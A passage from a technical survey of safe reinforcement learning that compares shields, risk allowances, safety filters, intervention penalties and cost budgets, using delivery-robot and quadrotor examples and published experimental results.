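The difficulty goes beyond this way of dividing risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield of the usual kind can both enforce a limit on the total probability of harm and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Suppose half of a robot's episodes start in the east aisle and half in the west aisle. Each aisle has a safe, slow path and a shortcut that always ends in a collision. The limit on the total probability of collision is 0.5.

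A robot that takes the shortcut in only one aisle, east or west, stays within the limit, but a robot that takes it in both aisles always collides. When a robot in the east aisle chooses the shortcut, the shield has no information about what that robot would have done in the west aisle. If the shield allows the shortcut in both aisles, it permits a robot that always collides, but if it blocks the shortcut in either aisle, it interferes with an acceptable robot.

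Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about situations the agent didn't encounter. It enforces the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the same actions as an absolute shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the best about those situations and restricts the agent to the safest actions once the agent has taken too much risk. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions but gives a weaker guarantee.

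They also define a saturated shield, which enforces the limit and can't allow any further policy without breaking it. For the two aisles, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only in the east and another allows it only in the west. They have no algorithm that computes such a shield directly, but they can get closer to one by starting with a strict shield and adding permissions for particular sequences of states and actions. The shield stays safe throughout, but making it permissive may require recording a very large number of sequences.

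### Carrying a risk allowance

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) keep approved risks from adding up by making the agent specify in advance how it will use them. Each state includes a risk allowance, q, which limits the probability of harm from that point on. The allowance starts at p, the limit for the whole episode.

At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns an allowance α(s′) to every possible next state. The shield permits the choice only if it meets two conditions:

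1. The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, is at most q.
2. The allowance for each state is at least β(s′), an upper estimate of the lowest achievable probability of harm from that state.

The first condition prevents the agent from creating extra allowance, and the second prevents it from setting an allowance too low for any policy to meet. An unsafe state always has an allowance of 1, because the harm has already happened.

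In the four-move example, p is 0.10. If the robot starts with a fast move, it collides with probability 0.08 and otherwise continues with a new allowance q′. The first condition becomes

0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × q′ ≤ 0.10

so q′ can be at most about 0.022. Another fast move would need an allowance of 0.08, so the shield blocks it. The robot may still choose at random between a fast and a slow move, as long as the probability of the fast one is at most about 27%. With that mixture and slow moves afterwards, the total risk is exactly 0.10. If the robot starts with a slow move instead, it keeps its full allowance.

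The agent can also assign a larger allowance to some next states than to others. In the two-aisle example, it can assign 1 to the east aisle and 0 to the west, for an average of 0.5. The shield then permits the shortcut only in the east. A different robot could make the opposite choice. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' result, because their shields don't receive a plan for places that the agent hasn't reached.

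Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions using only the current state and allowance causes harm with probability at most p (their Theorem 1). The same limit applies when the agent follows that policy in the original environment. The guarantee doesn't depend on how much the agent has learned, so it also covers the policies the agent uses during training.

By their Theorem 2, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much return as the best policy of any kind that meets the limit, including policies that remember the past. If β is an overestimate, the shield may exclude some useful policies. The best return under the shield approaches the optimum as β becomes more accurate, provided that some policy has a probability of harm strictly below p.

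With a limit of 0.05, the delivery robot can therefore take the short route with probability 0.375 and earn 7.5, as it does under a cost budget. But under this shield, it meets the limit during training as well as afterwards.

The theorems limit the probability of harm, so some harm can still occur. If an agent trains for 10,000 episodes with p = 0.05, an average of up to 500 may end in harm. Low risk in some states can also offset high risk in others, as with a budget on expected cost.

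The proofs also require the designers to know the probabilities that affect safety. The estimate β must not be too low in any state. The simplest method of calculating it starts at zero and works upwards, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use interval iteration, which also calculates an upper bound. Adding allowances makes the learning problem larger and can slow training, but in their experiments the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout.

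### Shields for continuous control

A shield for a grid can check a short list of actions one by one. A robot that can set its motors to any speed has infinitely many actions, so engineers often use a filter that finds the safe action nearest to the one the agent proposed. If u is the proposed action, the filter solves

minimise ‖v − u‖² over all safe actions v

This operation, called projection, leaves u unchanged if u is already safe. To compute the projection, engineers need a mathematical description of the safe actions.

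One way is a control barrier function, b(s), which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A common form of the rule for discrete steps is

b(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) · b(s)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If b starts at zero or more, it can never become negative. A smaller κ makes the agent approach the boundary more gradually.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. Let b be its distance from the wall minus 0.5, and let κ be 0.2. At a distance of 2.5 metres, b is 2 and must be at least 1.6 after the next step, so the robot can move at most 0.4 metres towards the wall. If the agent proposes moving 1 metre, the filter reduces this to 0.4 metres. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter allows at most 0.2 metres, so the robot slows down as it gets closer.

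This function works only if the robot can stop immediately. A heavier robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so its barrier function must also subtract the braking distance. For a complicated machine, the main difficulty is finding a function that always leaves at least one permitted action. The states where such a function is zero or more play the same role as a winning region.

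A predictive safety filter avoids the need for a formula that covers every state. It uses a model to search for a safe plan that starts with the proposed action, or with an action as close to it as possible. Model predictive shielding, which Könighofer and colleagues discuss in their paper on online shielding, is a simpler version with a backup policy, a controller already known to be safe under certain conditions. Before each action, the method carries out these steps:

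1. It predicts the state that the agent's action would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup policy from that state for k steps.
3. If the backup policy reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, without causing harm on the way, the method approves the agent's action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

For the heavy robot, the backup policy could be to brake until it stops. The method would allow an acceleration only if the robot could still stop in time afterwards. As long as the model is accurate and the robot starts in a state where braking works, each allowed action leads to another state where braking works, so the robot can still brake safely if the next action fails the check.

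Könighofer and colleagues point out that a backup policy restricts an agent more than a shield that lets it choose among all the safe actions. For example, a backup policy that only brakes may stop a robot when steering round an obstacle would have been safe. Projection usually changes the agent's action less, but it requires more computation at each step.

Checking a single predicted path isn't enough if disturbances can push the robot off it. A method by Kochdumper and others, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* classes as a post-shield, uses geometric shapes called zonotopes to enclose all the states the robot could reach. It then projects the agent's action onto one that keeps those shapes clear of unsafe states.

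## What a shield does to the policy behind it

When an agent trains behind a shield, it never sees the results of the actions the shield blocks. This can speed up or slow down training, and it can produce a policy that is safe only while the shield is running.

### Faster and slower learning

A shield leaves the agent with fewer actions to try, and it prevents harm that would otherwise end episodes early. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to reach its goal, and an untrained policy has a 10% chance of crashing at each step. Without a shield, about 12% of its early episodes (0.9²⁰) last long enough for it to reach the goal, compared with all of them under an absolute shield.

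In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found that shielded agents earned more reward than unprotected ones at the start of training and converged at a similar speed or faster. They attribute this partly to the shielded agents having fewer actions to choose from. They also note that an unprotected agent may learn more about its environment, because it sees what unsafe actions do.

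Corrections also change which safe actions the agent tries. A projection filter moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries actions on the edge far more often than those inside it. In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, an action on the edge often left few safe actions for the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost none. A shield that substitutes a random safe action avoids this concentration at the edge but makes the agent's behaviour more random.

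### Which action gets the credit

After the shield corrects an action, the learning algorithm needs a record of what happened, which can take several forms. Suppose the delivery robot chooses the short route, but the shield makes it stay put and it receives a reward of 0.

| What the algorithm records | Lesson for the robot |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | The short route earned 0 |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | The short route earned less than 0 |
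| Executed action | Staying put earned 0 |
| Both of the last two | The short route earned less than 0, and staying put earned 0 |

Recording the executed action accurately describes the warehouse itself, while recording the proposed action accurately describes the warehouse with the shield in place. In the second case, the agent learns that choosing the short route earns 0, which stops being true if someone removes the shield.

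The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, assume that their data come from the current policy. If the policy rarely chooses to stay put but the shield often makes it do so, recording the executed action breaks this assumption. Off-policy algorithms, such as deep Q-learning, can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

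Krasowski and colleagues tested three kinds of shield on two simulated tasks. Masking is a pre-shield, and replacement and projection are post-shields. One task was to balance a pendulum upright. The other was to hold a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that could move only in a vertical plane near a fixed point despite random disturbances. All three shields used the same set of safe states.

The researchers trained five types of agent, with ten runs each: deep Q-learning, two versions of PPO, and two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and soft actor-critic. No shielded agent violated the safety limits, but the unshielded agents did so during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

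On the quadrotor task, replacement with a random safe action earned the most reward on average and altered a much smaller share of actions than projection did. The comparison with masking is less informative because a mask makes no corrections to count, so the researchers measured the size of the permitted action set instead. Their mask for continuous actions also had to be a box centred on the full range of actions, which can exclude many safe ones. They report that masking worked well where the agent chose from a short list of actions.

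When the shield corrected an action, recording the proposed action with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. A constant penalty for each correction was enough, and the resulting agents earned more reward than the average unprotected agent. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. They recommend the penalty where possible, but warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning than these two.

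### Action aliasing

Without a penalty, agents that learned from their proposed actions did significantly worse with projection than with replacement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) links such results to "action aliasing", in which the filter corrects many different unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so the agent can't tell them apart.

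The robot in the last section must keep its distance from a wall. When it is 2.5 metres from the wall, its filter allows a move of at most 0.4 metres. The filter reduces proposals of 0.5, 1 and 3 metres to 0.4, so all three lead to the same next state and the same reward. If the best move is 0.2 metres, an agent that proposes 1 metre should propose less. But lowering the proposal to 0.9 metres doesn't change the move or the reward, so small adjustments give the agent no reason to keep lowering it.

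When an action has several components, the agent loses only part of this information. Projection removes differences between proposals at right angles to the edge of the safe set but keeps differences along the edge. At a corner, more information is lost because proposals lying in a range of directions from the corner all lead to the same action.

### Correcting in the environment or in the policy

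Engineers can treat the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The same safe action reaches the robot either way, but the learning algorithm works differently.

If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm can work without any information about it. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each action, and then adjust the policy towards actions with higher estimates. With the wall filter, a perfect critic would give every proposal above 0.4 metres the same value, so it would provide no direction for improvement among them. A real critic makes errors, which can create slight differences between its estimates that still move the policy.

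If the filter belongs to the policy, the critic judges only the executed action. The algorithm then has to calculate how a change in the proposal would change that action. For the wall robot, the executed move is

Φ(u) = min(u, 0.4)

where u is the proposed move. The slope of Φ is 1 below 0.4 and 0 above it. The algorithm multiplies the critic's advice by this slope, so for any proposal above 0.4 it multiplies by zero. Errors in the critic can't help here, because the zero comes from the filter itself.

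Markgraf and colleagues prove two results about how the designs compare, assuming that the safe actions in each state form a convex set (one with no holes or dents):

- **The best achievable return is the same.** Any policy followed by the filter produces the same behaviour whether engineers count the filter as part of the environment or the policy. Any safe policy is also available in both designs.
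- **For some algorithms, training is identical too.** This holds if the policy chooses at random from a learned distribution and the critic estimates only the value of states. If two such agents start with the same parameters, every update is the same.

The second result covers advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm, but not TD3, which learns a single action for each state and a critic that estimates how good each action is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore tested both algorithms on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump.

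One tested remedy for aliasing keeps the filter in the environment and subtracts a penalty from the reward for each correction. The penalty is a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. This restores a slope in the reward across proposals that the filter corrects to the same action. At w = 1, the wall robot loses 0.36 for proposing 1 metre but only 0.01 for proposing 0.5 metres.

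When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't remove the zero slope, so the remedy must act directly on the policy update. One option is to add the squared distance between the proposed action and the safe set to the loss that the update minimises, but this pulls proposals only as far as the set's edge. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a separate critic that predicts all future penalties. This critic can move the policy further inside the set if that would avoid later corrections.

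The table gives mean returns for TD3 over seven training runs, where less negative is better. The columns with remedies show the best result among the settings tested.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacle course | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
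| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, placing the filter in the policy was much worse than placing it in the environment on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the other design on all four, according to the researchers' statistical tests. However, the comparison favours the filter in the policy, because the last column takes the best of eight settings and the penalty column the best of four. Filtering in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Placing the filter in the environment is therefore a reasonable default, and Markgraf and colleagues call it a strong baseline.

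### What a penalty for each intervention does

An agent can avoid an intervention penalty without giving up any return, because it can propose the corrected actions itself. In theory, the best return is therefore the same at every penalty weight. The penalties for harm described earlier, by contrast, can make a useful but risky action unattractive.

The weight matters a great deal in practice. The next table shows Markgraf and colleagues' results with the filter in the environment. Each cell gives the mean return, then the mean number of interventions per episode after training.

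| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 / 0 | −13.2 / 0 | −29.3 / 0 | −45.5 / 0 |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 / 170 | −32.9 / 1 | −24.6 / 0.5 | −156.4 / 39 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 / 194 | −49.8 / 170 | −43.8 / 64 | −42.8 / 46 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | −66.1 / 200 | −50.5 / 162 | −52.8 / 98 | −51.5 / 80 |
| Obstacle course, TD3 | −34.2 / 84 | −34.2 / 86 | −32.7 / 80 | −48.1 / 97 |
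| Obstacle course, A2C | −19.5 / 57 | −22.0 / 66 | −41.3 / 97 | −56.1 / 100 |
| Building, TD3 | −16.1 / 17 | −18.7 / 3 | −20.0 / 0.4 | −20.9 / 0 |
| Building, A2C | −14.1 / 17 | −14.1 / 13 | −13.9 / 7 | −13.4 / 2 |

The penalty helped most on the quadrotor task and with A2C on the pendulum. In both tasks the target position is safe, so moving towards safety also improves performance. TD3 on the pendulum hardly needed correcting even without a penalty, and adding one only lowered its return.

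On the obstacle course, an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, so the best safe action is usually on the edge of the safe set. Agents vary their actions randomly while they learn, and near the edge this variation triggers corrections and penalties. This may explain why large penalties lowered the return on this course.

More surprisingly, large penalties increased the number of interventions on that task. One possible reason is that the penalty depends on squared distance. A hundred corrections of 0.1 have the same total penalty as one correction of 1, so an agent can keep its penalties low while the filter slightly corrects every step.

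A constant penalty would discourage those small corrections more strongly, but it wouldn't show the agent which unsafe proposals are closer to being safe. Markgraf and Althoff found in 2023 that agents trained with a distance-based penalty often outperformed agents trained with a constant penalty or none. Markgraf and colleagues report that *Safety Filtering While Training* (Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2025) confirmed this in experiments with a real quadrotor.

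### Dependence on the shield

A high return behind a shield doesn't show that the agent has learned to act safely. On the quadrotor task, the quadrotor stayed safe, but the unpenalised A2C policy averaged 199.9 interventions per episode with almost no variation, which suggests that the filter corrected nearly every action the policy proposed.

The delivery robot shows how this dependence can arise. Suppose a post-shield blocks the short route and sends the robot along the long one. Both choices now earn 6, so the robot has no reason to prefer the long route. If it chooses between them at random, its collision rate is 2% with the shield and 6% without it. If the shield instead makes the robot stay put, choosing the short route earns 0, and the robot learns to choose the long route itself. A replacement rule that preserves the agent's reward can therefore make the agent more dependent on the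 shield.

A pre-shield causes a different problem. The robot never tries the short route, so its estimate for that route stays at its initial value. If that value is above 6, the robot will take the short route as soon as someone removes the shield.

Some designs deliberately separate safety from the learned policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) pairs a learned policy with a simple backup controller, as in model predictive shielding, but doesn't require the designers to know exactly how the system moves. They must supply the backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. The method uses the shielded agent's experience to train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and how uncertain the prediction is.

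The learned policy acts only if this model gives a probability of at least 1 − εₜ that the backup controller could still return the system safely to that region within N steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the combined system stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − ε if it starts in the region and the allowances εₜ add up to ε. This is the cautious way of dividing risk described in the last section. For example, a total risk of 0.05 over 1,000 steps leaves 0.00005 for each step. The guarantee also depends on the statistical model being well calibrated.

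The agent improves its policy in situations simulated by the model, where unsafe actions do no damage. The shield therefore doesn't limit its exploration, which removes one of the drawbacks of blocking. But the theorem covers only the learned policy and backup controller together, so it gives no assurance about the learned policy without its shield. It would hold even if that policy crashed whenever it acted alone. Goodall and Belardinelli present this as an advantage, because engineers only have to verify the simple controller, not a neural network.

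### Combining a shield with a penalty or a budget

Adding a penalty or budget can reduce this dependence, but only if it applies to the actions the agent proposes. When a shield works, we can learn little about the policy from the harm that occurs. The table shows this for the delivery robot when the shield replaces the short route with the long one.

| Added during training | Value of choosing short | Value of choosing long | What the robot learns |
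|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | No preference |
| Penalty of 100 per collision | 4 | 4 | No preference |
| Budget of 0.05 collisions | 6 | 6 | No preference |
| Penalty of 1 per intervention | 5 | 6 | To choose the long route |

The collision penalty doesn't affect the choice because both options lead to the long route, with its collision rate of 2%. The collision budget has no effect either, because the robot is always under budget and a Lagrange multiplier would fall to zero. Even a very small intervention penalty, however, breaks the tie in favor of choosing the long route, because the shield has already removed the extra reward on the short one. Without a shield, the collision penalty had to be more than 50 per collision to outweigh that reward.

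Designers could also set a budget for how often the shield intervenes. If the robot may propose the short route in at most 5% of episodes, its collision rate without the shield would be at most 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.024, or 2.4%, close to the 2% it has with the shield. With a budget, designers choose how much the robot may depend on the shield, whereas the right penalty weight varies from task to task.

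Independence from the shield can reduce performance. On the building task, TD3 with w = 2 needed no interventions in its tests, but its mean return fell from −16.1 to −20.9. A2C came close to independence on the same task while slightly improving its return, so the loss isn't inevitable.

However, a shield isn't safe to remove just because it rarely intervenes. If a policy proposes an unsafe action in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The shield briefly corrects each one, but without it a single mistake can take the agent into a state that the shield had always kept it out of, so the agent has never practised recovering from it.

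## What each approach must know in advance

Suppose a new delivery robot could be in either of two warehouses that look identical. In one, the left aisle is safe and the right aisle always leads to a collision. In the other, the reverse is true. However the robot chooses its first aisle, it has at least a 50% chance of a collision in at least one of the warehouses. An agent with no information about which actions cause harm has to risk causing harm to find out.

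Penalties and cost budgets determine how the learning algorithm responds to a cost, which it receives only after the harm has occurred. A shield can prevent even the first collision, but only if someone has already given it a correct safety model.

### Counting violations during training

Theorists usually measure performance during training as regret, which adds up how far each policy the agent runs falls short of a standard. For costs, the standard is the budget. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define this regret in two ways. If πₖ is the policy in episode k, then

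signed total = Σ (C(πₖ) − d)

total excess = Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

An episode under budget offsets one over budget in the signed total, but not in the total excess. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls the signed total weak regret and the total excess strong regret.

The difference matters for Lagrangian methods, whose policies often swing from one side of the budget to the other. With a budget of 0.05, the delivery robot's multiplier settled into a cycle of three updates on the short route and five on the long one. If each policy runs for one episode, a cycle adds up as follows:

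| Route | Episodes | Cost minus budget, per episode | Signed total | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Long | 5 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | – | 0 | 0.15 |

After 80,000 episodes, the signed total is still zero, while the total excess is 1,500 expected collisions.

However, total excess doesn't measure collisions directly. A robot that chooses at random before each trip, taking the short route 37.5% of the time, has as many collisions on average as the alternating robot but no excess, because its policy is always exactly on budget. The distinction matters most when each policy runs for a long time. With 1,000 episodes per update, the alternating robot has about 100 collisions in each of three batches and then about 20 in each of the next five, while the random robot has about 50 in every batch.

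Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms that learn in an unknown environment with finitely many states. Two of them solve a version of the linear program before every episode. Their total excess over K episodes grows at most in proportion to √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. For the other two, which use Lagrange multipliers, the researchers could bound only the signed total, in which episodes under the budget offset episodes over it.

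A shrinking average doesn't make early training safe. The first of the linear-programming algorithms keeps a set of environments that fit the data so far and chooses the best policy for the most favourable one. A delivery robot that worked this way would use the short route every time until its records ruled out a collision rate of 0.05 or less. Ruling this out with 95% confidence would take about 740 short trips, with about 74 collisions, according to a rough estimate from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average.

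Whether an efficient multiplier method could also keep its total excess low remained open until Müller and colleagues found one. They add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) + τ(H(π) + ½λ²)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and τ is a small constant. The policy maximises this expression while the multiplier minimises it. When the delivery robot's routes are tied, the entropy term favours a mixture of them, so the policy changes gradually with λ instead of jumping, and the swings die out. The other term makes the cost settle above the budget by τλ. With λ near 50 and τ = 0.0001, the robot's cost would be 0.055 instead of 0.05, so longer training calls for a smaller τ.

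Müller and colleagues prove that the total excess then grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Their proof covers environments with finitely many states and assumes that some policy stays strictly within every budget. When they tested small environments, the average excess per episode shrank with the new terms but not without them.

### Why zero violations require a known safe policy

A guarantee that every policy stays within budget must also cover the first episode, when the agent has no data. As the two identical warehouses show, such a guarantee is impossible unless the designers supply at least one policy they know is safe.

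Efroni and colleagues describe earlier work on conservative exploration, in which the agent starts from such a baseline, builds up credit by following it, and uses that credit to try other actions. They report that these algorithms have strong guarantees but are too cautious to perform well. A 2020 method by Zheng and Ratliff keeps every policy within budget with high probability, but it requires a safe initial policy and known transition probabilities.

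The safe policy must also leave some of the budget unused. The delivery robot's budget is 0.05, and staying put has a cost of 0. If the robot knows nothing about the long route, it must allow for a collision on every trip, so it can take that route in only 5% of episodes. After 4,000 episodes, it will have made about 200 long trips with about four collisions. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the collision rate below about 0.116 at 95% confidence, so the robot can take the long route in 43% of episodes. But if its only known safe policy had a cost of 0.05, it couldn't try anything else.

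Designers could let the agent exceed its budget early on, up to a total excess fixed in advance. It must then be able to return to a safe policy before it reaches that cap. If no safe policy is known, the agent could reach the cap before it finds one.

### A shield that learns probabilities

Several recent shields work without a complete safety model. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires the designers to know which states are unsafe and which moves are possible, but not how likely each move is. It counts the moves the agent observes and uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it recomputes the shield using the worst probabilities in each range.

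This caution can prevent the shield from ever improving. With a limit of 0.05, a cautious shield would block the delivery robot's long route until data from about 2,050 trips, including about 41 collisions, showed with 95% confidence that the route was safe enough. But the robot can't make those trips while the shield blocks the route.

The researchers solve this by having the agent pick at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks, in 5% of steps. In a 100-step episode, the chance of at least one such step is over 99%, so the shield can't guarantee safety during training. The ranges are also guaranteed only if the designers calculate them with Hoeffding's inequality. The default method produces useful ranges from less data but guarantees correct probabilities only in the limit of unlimited data.

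The researchers tested the shield in five small simulated environments, with 100 runs per setting. The shield was meant to keep the probability of harm within its horizon below 5%. The table shows how the horizon affected the final policies. Each cell gives the return, then the probability of an unsafe episode.

| Environment | 25 steps | 100 steps (default) | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.89 / 8.3% |
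| Antlion | 5.71 / 4.2% | 5.27 / 4.4% | 5.33 / 3.1% |
| Sinkholes | 56.31 / 3.7% | 57.05 / 3.7% | 57.18 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 9.57 / 40.1% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% |
| Gravity | 22.16 / 21.5% | 8.27 / 4.0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

Without a shield, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe in Crossroads and 99.2% in Gravity, even though the agent received a strong penalty for violations. The default shield reduced both figures to 4% or less, and in most environments it allowed about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities.

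Designers also need to know how far ahead danger can lie. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows that road for 100 steps. Shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let it take the dangerous road.

In Aircraft, where the agent must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes at the default horizon. The shield rarely had enough data to approve any action, so it usually fell back on the actions that looked safest. Frequently visited states had narrower ranges and therefore looked safer, which kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route.

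### A shield computed from past records

The agent doesn't need to explore if someone has already collected the data. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from a fixed dataset. They also assume that the designers can label the unsafe states and know which moves are possible.

The method uses Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin around each estimated probability. The designers choose a total chance of error for the model, and the method divides it among all the moves. With a total of 0.1 and 1,000 moves, the margin is about ±0.22 for an action with 100 records and ±0.022 for one with 10,000. The shield then blocks any action whose risk could exceed the threshold within those margins.

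In this example, there is a probability of at least 0.9 that every action the shield allows is actually within the threshold, as long as the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The guarantee requires every state to have a sufficiently safe action. Like the adaptive shield's guarantee, it does not account for past risk.

Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with algorithms designed to improve on the policy that produced the records. Where records are scarce, one of these algorithms copies the old policy. The shielded version moves the old policy's probability for blocked actions to allowed ones, so copying doesn't bring back unsafe behaviour.

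Each experiment ran 1,000 times in four simulated environments. When the dataset was small, the shielded algorithms generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones, especially in their worst runs. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run for every size of dataset. In Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, small datasets produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

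The researchers report returns but not violations. Only unsafe states had negative rewards, so a negative return means the policy sometimes reaches one, but a policy with a positive return may still do so. With the shield, average returns stayed above zero in three of the four environments.

Collecting such records in a real warehouse could have caused many collisions, because the policies that produced them acted at random half the time in three environments and 95% of the time in the fourth.

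### A shield that learns expected costs

PROSH (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), a method designed for cost budgets, requires only a cost signal and a budget, not a map of possible moves. Like the risk-allowance shield described earlier, it adds the remaining allowance to the state, but the allowance limits expected cost instead of the probability of harm.

A neural network called the backup critic estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. The agent proposes a random mixture of actions and assigns a cost allowance to each. The shield raises any allowance below the critic's estimate. If the average allowance then exceeds the remaining cost budget, the shield mixes in enough of the action the critic rates safest to bring the average back within the budget.

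If Δ is the critic's largest error in any state, then under certain conditions on the starting allowance x₀, the expected discounted cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows the cost to exceed the starting allowance by 10. The bound is weakest at the start of training, when the critic has been trained on few harmful outcomes and its errors may be large. For example, if an untrained critic gave the delivery robot's short route a cost of zero, the shield would always allow that route until collisions corrected the estimate. The designers also can't calculate Δ without knowing the true costs.

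Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested PROSH on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs per task and cost limits of 5 or 10. They report that its cost stayed within the limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. On the two navigation tasks, its average cost was within the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it, and CPO earned more reward. Two algorithms that combined TD3 with a multiplier exceeded the limit on most tasks. Three runs per task are too few to establish how often PROSH would fail.

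### Harm that nobody records

All three approaches depend on someone identifying the harm. Suppose the delivery robot's long route crosses power cables, which the robot damages on 20% of its trips, but the designers record only collisions. An unprotected robot always takes the short route, so it never touches the cables.

All three methods reduce collisions but increase damage to the cables, which none of them measures. With a penalty of 100 per collision, the robot always takes the long route and damages the cables in 20% of episodes. A shield that blocks routes with a collision risk above 0.05 has the same result. With a budget of 0.05, the robot takes the long route 62.5% of the time, so it damages the cables in 12.5% of episodes.

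A shield also can't prevent harms that its model leaves out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shield that can keep an agent out of every state marked as a collision but can't ensure that the vision system identifies objects correctly.

The approaches differ more once someone notices the damage. Designers who know how it happens can compute a new shield and add it to the trained robot. With a penalty or budget, they have to change it to count the damage and then retrain the robot, which damages more cables unless they can use a simulator.

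### Errors in the safety model

Penalty and budget agents can train without a safety model, but designers often train them in a simulator to avoid real collisions. Errors in the simulator can then have the same effect as errors in a shield's model.

Suppose the designers believe the short route has a 4% collision rate, but the true rate is 10%. A shield with a limit of 0.05 allows the route. Two other robots, one trained with a budget of 0.05 and one with a penalty of 100, learn to always take it in a simulator with the same error. All three robots then collide in 10% of real episodes.

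Overestimating the collision rate affects the shield most. If the designers believe the long route's rate is 5.5% when it is actually 2%, the shield blocks both routes and the robot earns nothing. A budget agent trained on the same figure takes the long route in 91% of episodes, and a penalty agent takes it every time. The shielded robot also never makes the trips that would reveal the mistake.

Further learning can correct some of these errors. A robot that keeps adjusting its multiplier after training will respond to the extra collisions on the short route. The adaptive shield can correct its probabilities, but only for the moves on its list. If the designers forgot that boxes can slide off a shelf into the aisle, more data won't add that move.

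### Hidden parts of the state

Suppose the warehouse is crowded in half of all episodes, but the robot can't detect this when it chooses a route. The short route has a collision rate of 0.01 when the warehouse is empty and 0.19 when it is crowded, while the long route's rate is always 0.02.

A penalty or budget agent still learns the short route's correct average cost of 0.10, but it can't adapt to the crowd. With a penalty of 100, the robot always takes the long route, for a return of 6. If it could see the crowd, it would take the short route whenever the warehouse was empty, for an average return of 8 and a lower average cost of 0.015.

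The effect on a shield depends on how its designers treat the missing information. If they assume the warehouse is empty, a shield with a limit of 0.05 allows the short route, and the robot faces a risk of 0.19 whenever the warehouse is crowded. A cautious shield tracks every state the agent could be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. It would block the short route unless the robot could rule out a crowd.

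This caution takes a lot of computation, since even 20 possible states form more than a million sets to consider. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that finding policies for partly observed environments is hard and sometimes impossible for any algorithm, but that designers can settle for a shield that also blocks some safe actions. It cites 2023 work by Carr and others as evidence that such shields can guarantee safety in nontrivial examples and may speed up learning.

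### Assumptions that fail after training

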